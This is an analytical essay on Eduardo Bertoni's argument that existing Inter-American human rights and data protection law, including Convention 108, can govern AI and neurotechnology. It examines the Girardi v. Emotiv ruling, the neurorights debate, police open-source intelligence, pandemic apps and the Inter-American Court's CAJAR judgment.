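# Eduardo Bertoni on regulating AI through Inter-American human rights law

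## Bertoni's career and the Inter-American human rights system

Eduardo Bertoni is an Argentine lawyer who works on freedom of expression, data protection and the effects of new technology on human rights. He was the first director of Argentina's data protection authority and has held office in the Inter-American human rights system, the treaties and bodies through which the Organization of American States (OAS) protects human rights. He holds that governments should apply their existing human rights and data protection law to artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies before anyone drafts new rights.

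Judging that position requires knowing what the existing law is, which parts of it states must obey, and how much of the writing associated with Bertoni is his own. His fullest texts on new technology deal with neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter nervous system activity, often using AI to decode the signals. He has written less about AI itself.

### Rapporteur, regulator, teacher

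Bertoni was Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights from 2002 to 2005, according to his American University staff profile, *Eduardo Bertoni*. The rapporteur's office, which is part of the Commission, reports on threats to free expression in the member states and proposes standards, but it cannot give governments orders. Its work has since expanded to include AI. In March 2026 Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights organisation, replied to a consultation in which the office asked which public institutions use AI to support or make decisions that affect human rights. The office's examples included choosing welfare recipients and classifying risk in criminal justice.

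He also founded the Center for Studies on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information (CELE), a research centre at the University of Palermo's law school in Buenos Aires, and was its first director. He then became a regulator, with posts at the National Directorate for the Protection of Personal Data and the Agency for Access to Public Information (AAIP), which enforces both data protection and the public's right to government information. SembraMedia, an organisation that supports digital journalism, dates the two posts to 2016–2020. Argentina created the AAIP only in 2017, so he presumably worked at the older directorate first.

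While he ran the agency, Bertoni (2019) set out an early view of AI in a June 2019 column for the newspaper *La Nación*. He noted that people use the term "artificial intelligence" for mass data collection, for algorithms that turn inputs into outputs, and for machines that learn and then decide. He argued that AI and personal data go together under any of these definitions, so anyone who processes personal data must follow ethical guidelines and the laws in force, whatever AI technology is involved. His later argument extends this reasoning beyond data protection law.

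A second column, from September 2019, is less encouraging about what a law achieves in practice. Bertoni reported a survey in which almost 90% of Argentines considered the right to data protection important, but only 34% knew they had it and 22% knew how to complain about a violation. By then the agency had sanctioned a large global internet company and investigated public bodies, and it was promoting a bill to update the data protection statute.

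He then headed the South America office of the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights (IIHR) until December 2023. He now directs the Center for Human Rights and Humanitarian Law at American University's law school in Washington. The center's 2024–25 report lists events on neurotechnology and the metaverse, and *Human Rights and Technology* (2025), a summer course Bertoni taught at the university, also covered AI and facial recognition. His background is in free expression, data protection and human rights teaching rather than engineering or product safety, which helps explain why he turns first to rights and the bodies that enforce them.

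### Who makes the rules and who applies them

The member states of the OAS negotiate the system's treaties, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Most Latin American states have ratified the main treaty, the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969. The United States and Canada have not, so for them the Commission relies on a 1948 declaration of rights. This is a serious limit for AI policy, because many of the largest AI companies are based in the United States.

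Two bodies supervise the Convention. The Inter-American Commission monitors states, publishes reports, holds hearings (Bertoni took part in one on the moderation of internet content) and receives complaints from individuals and organisations. The Inter-American Court gives judgments that bind the state concerned. An individual cannot go straight to the Court. The usual path has four steps:

1. The person first uses the remedies that national courts offer. The Convention excuses this only in certain cases, for instance where no effective remedy exists or the courts delay without justification.
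2. The person files a petition with the Commission, which decides whether it can take the case.
3. If the Commission finds a violation, it makes recommendations to the state.
4. If the state does not comply, the Commission can send the case to the Court, provided that the state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

A current example is a June 2026 petition against Paraguay over access to information about state surveillance technology, including facial recognition. It is available from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US digital rights organisation. The petitioners address the rule on national remedies before explaining how the technology works, because a petition that does not meet that rule goes no further.

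The Court's judgments can come long after the events they concern. In October 2023 it held Colombia responsible for a systematic pattern of violations against members of CAJAR, a lawyers' collective, dating back to the 1990s. Sur's *CAJAR vs. Colombia* also credits the judgment with establishing a right to defend human rights, which the Convention does not list by name. So the Court can derive rights from the existing text without waiting for states to amend it. But a state that buys a face-matching system this year may replace it more than once before the Court rules on its use.

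A judgment of the Court can affect states that were not part of the case. Since *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006), the Court has held that judges in the states parties must check national law against the Convention as the Court interprets it. An Argentine or Mexican judge with an AI case may therefore apply Inter-American case law directly, which is probably the quickest way for the system to reach a new technology.

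Much else that comes out of the OAS is soft law, which guides states without binding them. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, a group of jurists who advise the OAS, produces a good deal of it. *El Comité Jurídico Interamericano ante los retos de la era digital* (Salazar Albornoz, 2022) presents the committee's work on privacy and personal data and on international law in cyberspace. In 2021 the committee approved a declaration on neuroscience and human rights, which Bertoni welcomed as timely in *De futuro o de presente* (2021). The committee followed it with a set of principles in March 2023, which Bertoni cited that August in his slides for a panel, *Neurotecnología y derechos humanos* (2023). A state does not break a treaty merely by ignoring these texts, but a court may use them to interpret one.

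Civil society groups also publish guides. EFF's *Tackling Arbitrary Digital Surveillance in the Americas* (2026) collects Inter-American standards on privacy, data protection and access to information and turns them into advice for governments. A standard in such a guide binds a state only if it comes from the Convention or the Court.

### What the American Convention requires

In *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2025), Agustina Del Campo, director of CELE, groups the Convention articles relevant to new technology under expression, privacy, equality and due process.

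Article 1.1 obliges states to respect the Convention's rights and to ensure them for everyone, without discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, language, religion, political opinion, national or social origin or economic status. Respecting a right means not violating it, but ensuring it requires the state to act. Del Campo reads this duty to act as enough to let a state place some obligations on private companies and limit especially sensitive uses of a technology. Article 24 says that everyone is equal before the law and has a right to its equal protection. The two articles overlap, but the Court applies Article 1.1 to discrimination in the enjoyment of a Convention right and Article 24 to unequal protection under national law generally.

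Under Article 2, states must bring their domestic law into line with the Convention. A government cannot excuse a violation on the grounds that its statutes allowed it or that it had not yet passed a relevant law.

Article 8 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time before a competent, independent and impartial judge. For people accused of crimes, it adds the presumption of innocence, the right to a defence and the right to appeal. In *Ivcher Bronstein v. Peru* (2001), the Court applied the article beyond courtrooms to any public authority whose decisions determine a person's rights, so an office that uses software to grant or refuse a benefit may well fall under it. Del Campo adds that due process requires reasoned decisions, which are hard to provide if an authority cannot explain its software's output.

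Article 11 protects privacy by forbidding arbitrary or abusive interference with private life. It does not mention personal data, but the Inter-American bodies treat data protection as part of privacy. In *Fontevecchia and D'Amico v. Argentina* (2011), the Court held that the state must also take positive steps to protect private life from interference by private persons and institutions, including the media.

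Article 13 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any medium. It is stricter than its European and United Nations counterparts because it expressly forbids prior censorship and indirect restrictions. A state may hold people liable for what they have said, under a clear law, to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. It may not stop them from speaking beforehand, with a narrow exception for public entertainments, to protect children. A law that made platforms filter lawful posts in advance would face an obstacle in the Americas that does not exist in the same form in Europe.

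A state may restrict most of these rights, but only if the restriction passes the three-part test. It must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

Suppose a welfare ministry wants to use software to search applicants' bank and phone records for signs of fraud. A clear, public law, not just an internal memorandum, would have to authorise the search. Preventing fraud would be a legitimate aim, but the ministry would also have to show that less intrusive means, such as auditing suspicious claims, would not work, and that the gain justified the intrusion on thousands of honest applicants. A family that lost its benefit could also demand a hearing and reasons under Article 8, and if the software's errors fell mainly on Indigenous applicants, the state would have to answer under Articles 1.1 and 24. None of this requires a definition of AI.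 The test's weakness is the word "necessary", because its application depends heavily on the judge and on whatever evidence the ministry agrees to disclose.

### Convention 108 and 108+

The data protection part of Bertoni's argument relies on Convention 108, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981. It commits its parties to basic rules on the automated processing of personal data, such as fair collection for specified purposes and a person's right to see and correct their data. Countries outside Europe can join, and Argentina did in 2019. Convention 108+, the version modernised by a 2018 protocol, adds special protection for biometric data, a right to have one's views considered before a significant decision based solely on automated processing, and a right to learn the reasoning behind such processing.

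Bertoni valued membership in Convention 108 because it would help Argentina investigate companies abroad and give it a voice in global debates, including those on the AI guidelines that the treaty's committee approved in 2019. In a September 2021 post on trust in digital societies, he wrote that existing data protection rules do not create enough trust, because states have not accepted them globally and a company sanctioned in one country can escape by disputing jurisdiction. Few Latin American countries had adequate laws or belonged to the convention, and he called for a new international treaty despite his preference for existing law.

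### The IIHR project on technological innovation

The IIHR, where Bertoni worked on these questions until the end of 2023, is an autonomous academic body for teaching, research and the promotion of human rights. The Court and the Republic of Costa Rica created it by agreement in 1980. It does not decide cases, and its publications can explain the Court's case law but have no legal force.

During Bertoni's tenure, the institute organised an online discussion with the Inter-American Dialogue, a policy organisation in Washington, on whether new technologies strengthen or weaken the rule of law. The announcement, Inter-American Dialogue's *New technologies*, listed four questions for the panel: what risks technology poses, what concrete cases there are in Latin America, how technology influences elections, and what governments should consider when they write laws on it. Its examples included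 San Francisco's ban on facial recognition and a Georgetown study of racial bias in police face databases. The panellists were Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, Carolina Botero of the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, and Carolina Tchintian of the Argentine policy institute CIPPEC. Bertoni gave the closing remarks.

Botero also contributed to the institute's larger effort, a project called "Technological Innovation and Human Rights", whose subtitle promises a dialogue that protects rights "without undermining innovation". Ford Foundation's *Technological Innovation and Human Rights*, the funder's grant record, shows $50,000 for work in South America, approved in August 2022 and running from January 2023 to July 2025. With that modest sum the IIHR commissioned four essays in 2023:

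| Author | Subject |
|---|---|
| Aguerre | AI and innovation in Latin America, with a plea for caution |
| Hinestroza-Arenas | Brain–computer interfaces, and whether human rights need "neurorights", proposed new rights for the mind and brain |
| Chomczyk Penedo | Blockchain (shared digital ledgers) in identity registers, voting, land registers and finance |
| Botero and de Brigard | Surveillance and facial recognition in policing |

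Del Campo then wrote a longer study examining the four essays in light of Inter-American standards. The Spanish original, Del Campo (2025), appeared in *Tecnologías emergentes y derechos humanos bajo la perspectiva del marco jurídico interamericano*, a book the IIHR published in San José that year under the project's title. CELE reissued the study in Spanish and English.

Bertoni's role in the project is less clear. He ran the office for the region the grant was meant to benefit, both when the foundation approved the money and when the institute commissioned the essays. This suggests that he oversaw the project's first year, but the grant record names no project director. He had left by the time the book came out. None of the four essays is his, and there is no evidence that he wrote a chapter or a foreword, although a foreword remains possible. Del Campo's study cites him for a separate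 2023 report on open-source intelligence, in which police or intelligence services gather publicly available information.

The book is therefore good evidence of the people Bertoni worked with and the questions they took seriously, but weak evidence of his own opinions. His opinions have to be drawn from texts under his own name, such as the columns and slides above and *Tecnologías y Derechos Humanos* (Bertoni, 2024), a piece for the Mexican newspaper *El Universal* published a few weeks after he left the institute.

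## Whether existing rights and data protection law are enough

Bertoni's column in *El Universal* on 22 January 2024 is his plainest statement that existing law is enough. An English version, *Do we have rights that protect us from the use of Neuro-technologies?* (2024), appeared that August. The column is about neurotechnology, and its reasoning applies to AI mainly where software infers something about a person.

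### The argument of the column

Bertoni starts with *Girardi v. Emotiv*, in which Chile's Supreme Court ruled for a former senator, Guido Girardi, against the maker of a headset that records brain activity. The judges cited Chilean law, but Bertoni stresses that they also cited existing international instruments on science and human rights, including the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and UNESCO's declarations on the human genome and on bioethics. Given these texts, he thinks it is misguided to claim that the catalogue of human rights has a gap.

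He then matches the dangers to rights that states already recognise. The right to privacy covers the information that brain activity produces. The rights to identity and self-determination apply to technology that could alter who someone is, and the right to equality applies to unequal access to devices that increase mental capacity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects the right to hold opinions without interference. The Inter-American Juridical Committee classes neural data as personal data, so all the rules on personal data apply.

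Bertoni concludes that new rights are unnecessary and may do harm. He writes that reforms like those in Mexico, Chile and Brazil could blur and undermine current standards, but he does not explain how. If a legislature announces a new right to mental privacy this year, for example, a company sued over what it did two years ago can argue that no such right existed then. Legislatures can guard against this, though. The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities spells out, for one group, rights that everyone already had, and nobody seriously reads it as proof that disabled people had none before.

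Near the end, Bertoni says that regulation should distinguish implants from external devices, recording from altering, and the central nervous system from the peripheral one. This caveat deserves more room than he gives it, because a general right to privacy contains none of these distinctions, so someone has to write more detailed rules.

### What the Chilean court decided

Emotiv sells the Insight, a wireless headband with sensors that pick up the brain's electrical activity. Girardi bought one and used it with the free version of the company's software. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without a paid licence. He complained that the company kept users' data for research even after they closed their accounts, and that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification and commercial reuse. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised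 the data. The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his claim, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023.

The Supreme Court found violations of the constitutional guarantees of physical and psychological integrity (Article 19 No. 1) and privacy (Article 19 No. 4). It reasoned that a company may not use a person's information for a new purpose without their knowledge and approval, and that research on people requires their express consent. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

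The judgment supports Bertoni less than he suggests, because the Court cited Chile's 2021 amendment to Article 19 No. 1. That amendment, of which Girardi was one of the main promoters, requires the law to "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information derived from it". Bertoni lists Chile's reform among the "hardly necessary" ones while relying on a judgment in which the judges used it.

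Still, the Court could probably have ordered the deletion without the 2021 amendment, because the constitution already protected psychological integrity and privacy, and the rule on consent to research came from a 2006 statute. A more detailed neurotechnology bill, introduced alongside the amendment, was not yet law. The international instruments Bertoni names provide weaker support than the national law, because most are declarations and none contains a rule about brain recordings.

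### The Juridical Committee's principles

Bertoni's other main authority is the Inter-American Juridical Committee's *Declaración de Principios Interamericanos en Materia de Neurociencias, Neurotecnologías y Derechos Humanos* (2023). Principle 3 is stronger than his summary of it. It classifies neural data as "highly sensitive" personal data and requires those who process them to adopt reinforced privacy and security measures and to limit decoding that could identify a person. Principle 4 requires free and informed consent, which the person may withdraw at any time.

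The Committee lists Bertoni among the nine members of its expert committee, so in the column he cites a text he helped to prepare, without saying so. Another member was Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist and leading campaigner for neurorights, and both sides can find support in the text. Principle 1, like Bertoni, treats neural activity as already protected by human rights norms. Principle 7 declares a right not to have one's "neurocognitive integrity" manipulated, which looks very much like a neuroright and uses a phrase that does not appear in the American Convention. Principle 9 calls on states to set up an independent, technically specialised authority to supervise the technology.

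### When an inference is personal data

The column says that data protection rules apply to neural data but doesn't explain how. Bertoni and Marcello Ienca, a bioethicist at the Technical University of Munich, explain this in *The Privacy and Data Protection Implication of the use of Neurotechnology* (2024), a paper for the committee that oversees Convention 108. They start from the Convention's definition of personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. Under that definition, a brain recording is personal data as long as it keeps any connection to the person it came from, such as a user account.

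They apply the same test to what software infers. They use "mental data" to mean any data from which someone can infer a person's thoughts, feelings or intentions, including eye movements, heart rate, facial expressions and tone of voice. Mental data that can be linked directly to an individual are personal data. So a model's inference that a named person is anxious falls under data protection law, whether it was drawn from electrodes or a voice recording, and even if it is wrong.

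Anonymizing brain scans does not always protect participants' identities. Bertoni and Ienca cite research in which face recognition software matched faces reconstructed from brain scans with photographs of the participants. They also distinguish two levels of exposure. At the first, neural data show statistical associations with a person's preferences, traits or health. At the second, a decoder recovers the content of a thought or perception, a possibility researchers long dismissed as science fiction.

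AI has made the second level more plausible. Bertoni and Ienca describe a 2023 experiment in which Tang and colleagues recorded the brain activity of podcast listeners in a scanner and used the early language model GPT-1 to reconstruct continuous language from it. The participants had to cooperate both in training the decoder and in using it. Bertoni and Ienca expect much larger models to increase decoding power exponentially. That conclusion seems premature, since a better language model produces more fluent guesses but adds no information to a blurry scan.

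### One recording, followed through the rules

Suppose a haulage company in Buenos Aires gives its drivers headbands that record brain activity, and a foreign supplier's AI model turns each recording into a fatigue score. The model rates one driver as drowsy and probably depressed, and the scheduling software then removes him from next week's shifts.

The recording and both inferences are personal data, because the company can link them to the driver. The company needed a legal basis and a specific purpose before collecting anything. Preventing accidents is a legitimate purpose, but the driver's consent is doubtful if he would lose work by refusing. Bertoni and Ienca warn about this sort of implicit coercion. The inference about depression concerns his health, which calls for extra safeguards in law. The company should not have drawn that inference, because it goes beyond the purpose of detecting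 fatigue.

The company also had to tell the driver why it was processing his data, who would receive them, whether the data would leave the country, how he could exercise his rights, and what technique it was using. Bertoni and Ienca would add an impact assessment focused on mental data, in which the company would describe the system's logic, test whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, and set out measures against the risks. It might have to change the algorithm as a result.

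When the software cancels his shifts, the driver can invoke the right to have his views considered. He might say that the headband had slipped. Afterwards he can ask to see the data, object to further processing, and have errors corrected or unlawfully processed data erased. Correcting "probably depressed" is much harder than correcting a misspelt name, because he would have to disprove a statement about his own mind.

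Bertoni and Ienca identify several places where these rules fit neural data badly:

- **Purpose limitation.** They call it "nearly inapplicable" to most neural recordings, because nobody can filter the signal so that it carries only the information needed. The headband cannot record fatigue alone. In practice the limit would have to fall on what the company computes and keeps.
- **Sensitive categories.** The Convention's list may not cover emotions or thoughts unrelated to health, sexuality, politics or religion. If the model reported that the driver was angry with his manager, that would be personal data but might get no special protection.
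- **Consent.** People cannot easily give informed consent to the collection of signals they are unaware of producing.
- **Data that identify nobody.** Data protection law does not reach them, so other safeguards would have to.

For most of these problems, the two authors propose new guidelines or interpretations rather than new treaty rights. A headband that also stimulated the driver's brain to keep him awake would lie further outside the framework, because the worst harm might not involve information. In that case, the law on bodily integrity and medical devices would matter more.

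The right concerning automated decisions also has a weaker basis than Bertoni and Ienca suggest. They call it a well-established principle of Convention 108, but it appears only in Convention 108+. In June 2026 Convention 108+ had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). For now the driver would have to rely on Argentine law.

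### Bertoni's own rule on explanations

In January 2019, Bertoni's agency, the AAIP, issued Resolution 4/2019, which sets criteria for applying the data protection statute of 2000. Under one criterion, a person may ask the organisation responsible to explain the logic it applied in a decision that rests solely on automated processing and causes them harmful legal effects or another significant negative effect.

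The agency derived this right from Article 15 of the statute, which only requires organisations to give people their information clearly and, where necessary, explain it in accessible language. Congress had not legislated on explanations of algorithms. The resolution illustrates Bertoni's method better than anything in the column, because a regulator applied an old, general duty to a new technology.

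It also shows that the method may achieve little. The driver has to ask for the explanation, so he must first know that software made the decision. If a supervisor glanced at the score and clicked "approve", the company could say that the decision was not solely automated. The criterion gives a right to an explanation but not to a different outcome, and it does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. A later director could also withdraw the criterion by issuing another resolution, whereas changing a right in a statute would take a vote in Congress.

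### The case for new rights

Ienca helped start the neurorights debate. In 2017 he and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty is a person's freedom to decide whether to use technology that acts on the mind. Psychological continuity protects the sense of being the same person over time. They argue partly that privacy law usually protects information that can be separated from its source, as a letter can from its writer. A brain signal is hard to separate from the person who produces it, and people have little control over what their brains reveal.

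Mental integrity and psychological continuity raise a further difficulty for Bertoni. Courts mostly understand harm to the mind as pain, trauma or illness. A stimulator that made a patient more impulsive or changed his loyalties might leave him healthy and even content. A judge could stretch the right to identity to cover this, but the patient, his doctor and the manufacturer would not know the limit until the judge ruled. With an explicit right, engineers and legislators would know in advance what to protect.

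Bertoni and Ienca report this case fairly and then take what they call a hybrid position. They write that states must rigorously interpret and apply existing rights before anyone creates neurorights from scratch. They fear rights inflation, in which so many interests become human rights that the idea loses its force. They also describe the opposite danger, "rights deflation", in which existing rights become so open to interpretation that they lose their content. Their remedy goes well beyond the column, since it includes writing mental privacy and cognitive liberty into legal frameworks and human rights instruments as "evolutionary interpretations" of privacy and freedom of thought. But Ienca had argued for reinterpreting rights in this way before, so the joint paper does not prove that Bertoni had changed his mind.

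The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz opposes neurorights more systematically. In Bertoni and Ienca's account, he objects that their proponents inflate rights, treat the brain as more exceptional than it is, reduce people to their brains and ignore earlier scholarship. He argues that the rights to bodily and mental integrity, privacy, and freedom of thought and opinion, backed by human dignity, already provide several layers of protection.

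Bublitz and Bertoni reach the same conclusion, but Bertoni relies heavily on the authority of a court and an OAS committee, while Bublitz argues from what the rights contain. Bublitz's case is stronger because it would still hold if a Chilean judgment went the other way. Bublitz also accepts amendments to ordinary legislation. If Europe's data protection regulation misses some neural data, legislators can add them to its list of sensitive categories. Bertoni and Ienca agree with him that human rights law is too general to provide detailed rules and that domestic law should supply them. This is in tension with Bertoni's complaint about legislative reforms in Latin America. He may object only to declaring new rights and not to detailed statutes, but he does not make that distinction in the column.

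By September 2024 he was more open to adding to existing law. Bellamy and Bertoni (2024), in *Neurodata*, call existing privacy laws "largely sufficient" but want policymakers to assess whether neural data need further legislation, standards, obligations or even rights. His co-author, Bojana Bellamy, heads a data policy centre at a law firm, so the wording may again be a compromise. They cite a study of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, 60% of which didn't tell customers how they handled neural data or what rights customers had. Many of the 30 were based in countries whose laws already require companies to give this information.

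That finding fits Bertoni's diagnosis that the problem is a failure to apply existing law. It is also awkward for him, because the existing rights he relies on had not made those companies comply, though a new right would not do so either. Chile had no data protection agency when Girardi sued. He was a former senator who could take a technology company to the Supreme Court, which most headset buyers would not do.

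The human rights scholar Sebastian Smart argued in 2025 that Latin America needs a new charter of rights and new institutions against AI-driven surveillance. The call for institutions is harder for Bertoni to dismiss than the call for a charter. People under secret surveillance often do not know they have anything to complain about, so a right that depends on their complaint does little for them. An independent body with power to inspect police systems could act without a complaint. A charter is more doubtful because governments would have to negotiate and ratify it, and those most inclined to spy on their citizens could stay out. But it could still set out prohibitions that courts would otherwise take years to derive from Article 11 of the American Convention.

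International bodies have recently moved towards more specific rules. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that UNESCO's recommendation, in force since 12 November 2025, urges governments to develop national regulations that protect mental privacy. In October 2026 a senior UN official presented a report by the Secretary-General on neurotechnology in justice systems. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, describes the report as a warning that the technology is outpacing human rights law.

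The recommendations are closer to Bertoni's position than that description implies. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), António Guterres asks states to treat neural data as highly sensitive personal data and to prohibit coercive uses such as brain-based lie detection. These are specific rules under existing rights, though they require new legislation in many countries.

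### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Convention 108 committee has been trying since 2024 to turn the Bertoni–Ienca paper into guidance. Its first outline, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on the use of Neurotechnology and Neural Data* (2024), cites the paper as its basis and calls the Convention a "robust framework".

The later drafts are less settled about how far existing law is sufficient. The introduction to the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025), dated 5 March, said that the risks of neural data "necessitate a re-evaluation of existing human rights frameworks". The version circulated for the June 2025 plenary had the same title and cover date, but "reaffirming" had replaced "re-evaluation". The draft of 2 September kept the idea of reaffirming existing frameworks, and by 11 February 2026 the phrase had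 become "reaffirmation and enforcement", in the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026).

The change brought the text closer to the view of Bertoni, who had written with Ienca in 2024 that existing rights must be "reaffirmed and strengthened". But there is no evidence that he made or requested the edit. The committee's member delegations commented on the drafts, and a rapporteur and the Secretariat also worked on them. The two experts submitted their own proposal alongside the main draft for the June 2026 meeting, so the committee's wording was not simply theirs.

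The new wording did not settle whether existing law is enough. The February 2026 draft still mentions the "lack of ready-made legal framework" at international and national level, and suggests that every jurisdiction should have a law that sets out the legal bases for processing. Under the draft, regulators should also look beyond neural data to the inferences that AI systems draw from them, alone or combined with social media and other data. The March 2025 draft went further in one respect, as it would have banned companies from inferring political beliefs or private memories from neural data for advertising, even with the person's consent. The committee presented this as an interpretation of the Convention, but a ban that overrides consent is close to a new rule.

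After its November 2025 plenary, the committee planned a second full reading for June 2026. At the June meeting, the delegations asked for another version and set a deadline of 2 July for comments, with adoption planned for the plenary of 18–20 November 2026. It is unclear whether the committee adopted the guidelines then, but they would be soft law even if it did.

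## State surveillance and algorithmic discrimination

People under state surveillance often have no visible sign that they are being monitored. Bertoni wrote about surveillance twice while he was at the IIHR, once on gathering public information online and once on the technology that governments used against COVID-19. Both texts deal with the data collection that automated surveillance depends on, though neither is mainly about AI.

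### Open-source intelligence

Bertoni's *Las prácticas OSINT, ¿son amigas o enemigas de los derechos humanos?* (2023), a report for CELE and three partner organisations, defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as the collection and analysis of openly accessible data for a particular purpose. For example, if health ministry staff gather public information about patients who took a certain drug, it becomes OSINT only when they analyse it, say to find out whether the results vary with age.

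Police forces, intelligence agencies, employers, academics and commercial data brokers all do this, usually without telling the people concerned. When Bertoni looked himself up on Spokeo, a US people-search site, he found phone numbers and addresses from when he had lived in the United States some 15 years before, so an investigator who relied on them would have gone to the wrong address.

Bertoni's central legal point is that making information public does not give everyone the right to process it. A phone number on a public profile is still personal data. Companies reply, as Emotiv did, that users accepted the terms, but consent to one purpose does not cover another. In an example Bertoni takes from the European Data Protection Board, a television company that has permission to use viewing habits to recommend films needs new consent before it lets other firms use those habits to target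 advertisements. By the same reasoning, someone who joins a social network has not agreed to let a stranger compile a file on them.

Police often do not need consent to use personal data. In May 2020 Argentina's security ministry issued a protocol that let police search "open digital sources" during the health emergency to prevent crimes ranging from selling fake medicines to money laundering and terrorism. Argentina's data protection statute does not require consent for data from unrestricted public sources or for data used to carry out state functions. The AAIP, which Bertoni led until 2020, thought that both exceptions might apply. It added that the police still had to meet the statute's other requirements, such as those on data quality and security, and it suggested an impact assessment because of the likely scale of the searches.

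Bertoni worries that police could use the protocol to watch the whole population without the minimum suspicion that justifies state intervention. But he then says there seems to be a legal basis, and he treats what remains as an ethical question, like the old dispute over undercover agents who provoke crimes. He concedes too much, because the report cites the three-part test without applying it to the protocol, which may well fail at the first step. In its advisory opinion OC-6/86, the Inter-American Court said that the "laws" which may restrict Convention rights are general rules passed by an elected legislature. A ministerial resolution is not such a law, and a statute that waives consent does not obviously give the police a power to patrol.

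The Article 13 right to seek information makes Bertoni hesitate, since journalists and human rights investigators use the same methods as the police. He also finds it paradoxical to forbid people to collect personal data from a public register when access-to-information laws sometimes oblige the state to release the same data. An official weighs privacy against the public interest when someone files an access request, but nobody does this for OSINT.

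The paradox is real for a reporter but much weaker for a police force, because Article 13 gives rights to people, while the police need a legal power to collect information about them. Bertoni comes close to this distinction when he ranks the ethical objections to OSINT as strongest against states, weaker against private parties and weakest against academics who publish only aggregated or anonymised results. He concludes that it is hard to say that OSINT violates human rights in every case, but even harder to say that it does not.

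He also complains that nobody has measured who uses OSINT in the region, how much, or to what effect. CELE and its partners studied part of this in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, using a methodology Bertoni developed. They reviewed each country's rules and documented known cases of government surveillance.

### Pandemic apps and permits

Bertoni had been harsher about the Argentine protocol a year earlier. His article in *Revista IIDH* (2022), the IIHR's journal, summarises a study he directed of emergency measures in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. He assumes the three governments acted in good faith but finds that the safeguards against abusive interference were inadequate. He also finds that some measures may have failed the three-part test because decrees or administrative bodies, rather than laws, had authorised them. He asks whether people consented freely and whether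 the state collected more data than its purpose required.

| Country | System | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Online police patrols | Too few safeguards for such a wide range of offences; possibly an abusive interference with privacy |
| Argentina | CuidAR, a symptom-checking app | Doubtful consent, because everyone entering the country had to use it for at least 14 days |
| Chile | Comisaría Virtual, a police website for movement permits | Police registered the database almost five months late and did not say how long they would keep the data |
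| Chile | CoronApp, a symptom-checking app | Questionable amount of data; the ministry could change the terms without asking users again |
| Uruguay | Coronavirus UY, a health app | Voluntary, with code that outside institutions could ask to audit |

The Argentine app shows that consent offers little protection against a state. The rule covered citizens, who have a constitutional right to enter their own country, so Bertoni argues that their consent could not have been free. The AAIP answered that the state did not need consent because the statute allowed it to process health data for reasons of general interest. Bertoni would accept this reasoning if judges and regulators examined any such exception very strictly.

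Bertoni's argument from proportionality is better. CoronApp asked for users' names and identity numbers, and he quotes Derechos Digitales' point that it could have given the same advice to someone using an alias. A court could find the measure unnecessary on this ground, because there was a less intrusive way to reach the same end.

Bertoni ends by recommending clearer requests for consent and "privacy by design", which means building limits on data into a system from the start. Only privacy by design would have helped much, because an app that never asks for names cannot leak them. Clearer wording does not help a traveller who must sign the consent form to go home.

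### What the Court held on intelligence files

In his November 2023 report, Bertoni wrote that the Inter-American Court had not yet decided a case about the misuse of personal data. The Court had adopted such a judgment the month before, but did not release it until March 2024. It ruled in favour of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective (CAJAR). Colombian intelligence agencies had for years followed and wiretapped the group's members and kept files on them.

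The Court set conditions for intelligence work that go well beyond the general wording of Article 11:

- A law must state as precisely as possible which aims intelligence agencies may pursue and which methods they may use.
- A judge must authorise the more intrusive methods in advance. They include intercepting communications, tracking particular people and searching non-public databases of personal data.
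- Agencies must keep records of what they do, and a civilian body independent of them and of the executive must supervise them.

The Court also recognised a right to informational self-determination, meaning a person's control over data about themselves. People may find out what data public bodies hold on them and why, and may have the data corrected or deleted. This right extends to intelligence files. A state can withhold some of them, for instance to protect national security, but it needs a basis in law and must justify the refusal in the particular case. Colombia had not given the lawyers effective access to their files, and the Court ordered it to provide that access and to change its rules.

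The judgment supports Bertoni's argument, since the judges needed no new treaty. But it complicates his warning about new rights, because the Court applied the right to privacy and also recognized a separate right, which gave people something more definite to claim.

It is less clear how many of these requirements apply to police who read public posts. A program that follows one activist's accounts every day looks like tracking a particular person, so a judge should have to approve it. A general keyword search might not need a judge's approval, although the police would still need a precise law.

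### Faces as data

The most direct challenge to Bertoni's reliance on data protection came from within the IIHR project, in Carolina Botero and Juan de Brigard's essay on facial recognition, "Smile, you are being watched". Botero and de Brigard start with policing rather than software. As Del Campo summarises it, they place the cameras in a longer history of crime prevention, stereotypes and ideas about security, and ask what the state is likely to do with them.

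They object to treating a face as just another piece of sensitive data. In their view, this turns a person's most distinctive feature into a tradable asset and means limits are debated only within data protection law. They think a legalistic approach is not enough to understand the technology or protect people from it. Del Campo partly agrees. She says data protection follows a largely private-law logic of will, property and consent, which is poorly suited to questions of public interest.

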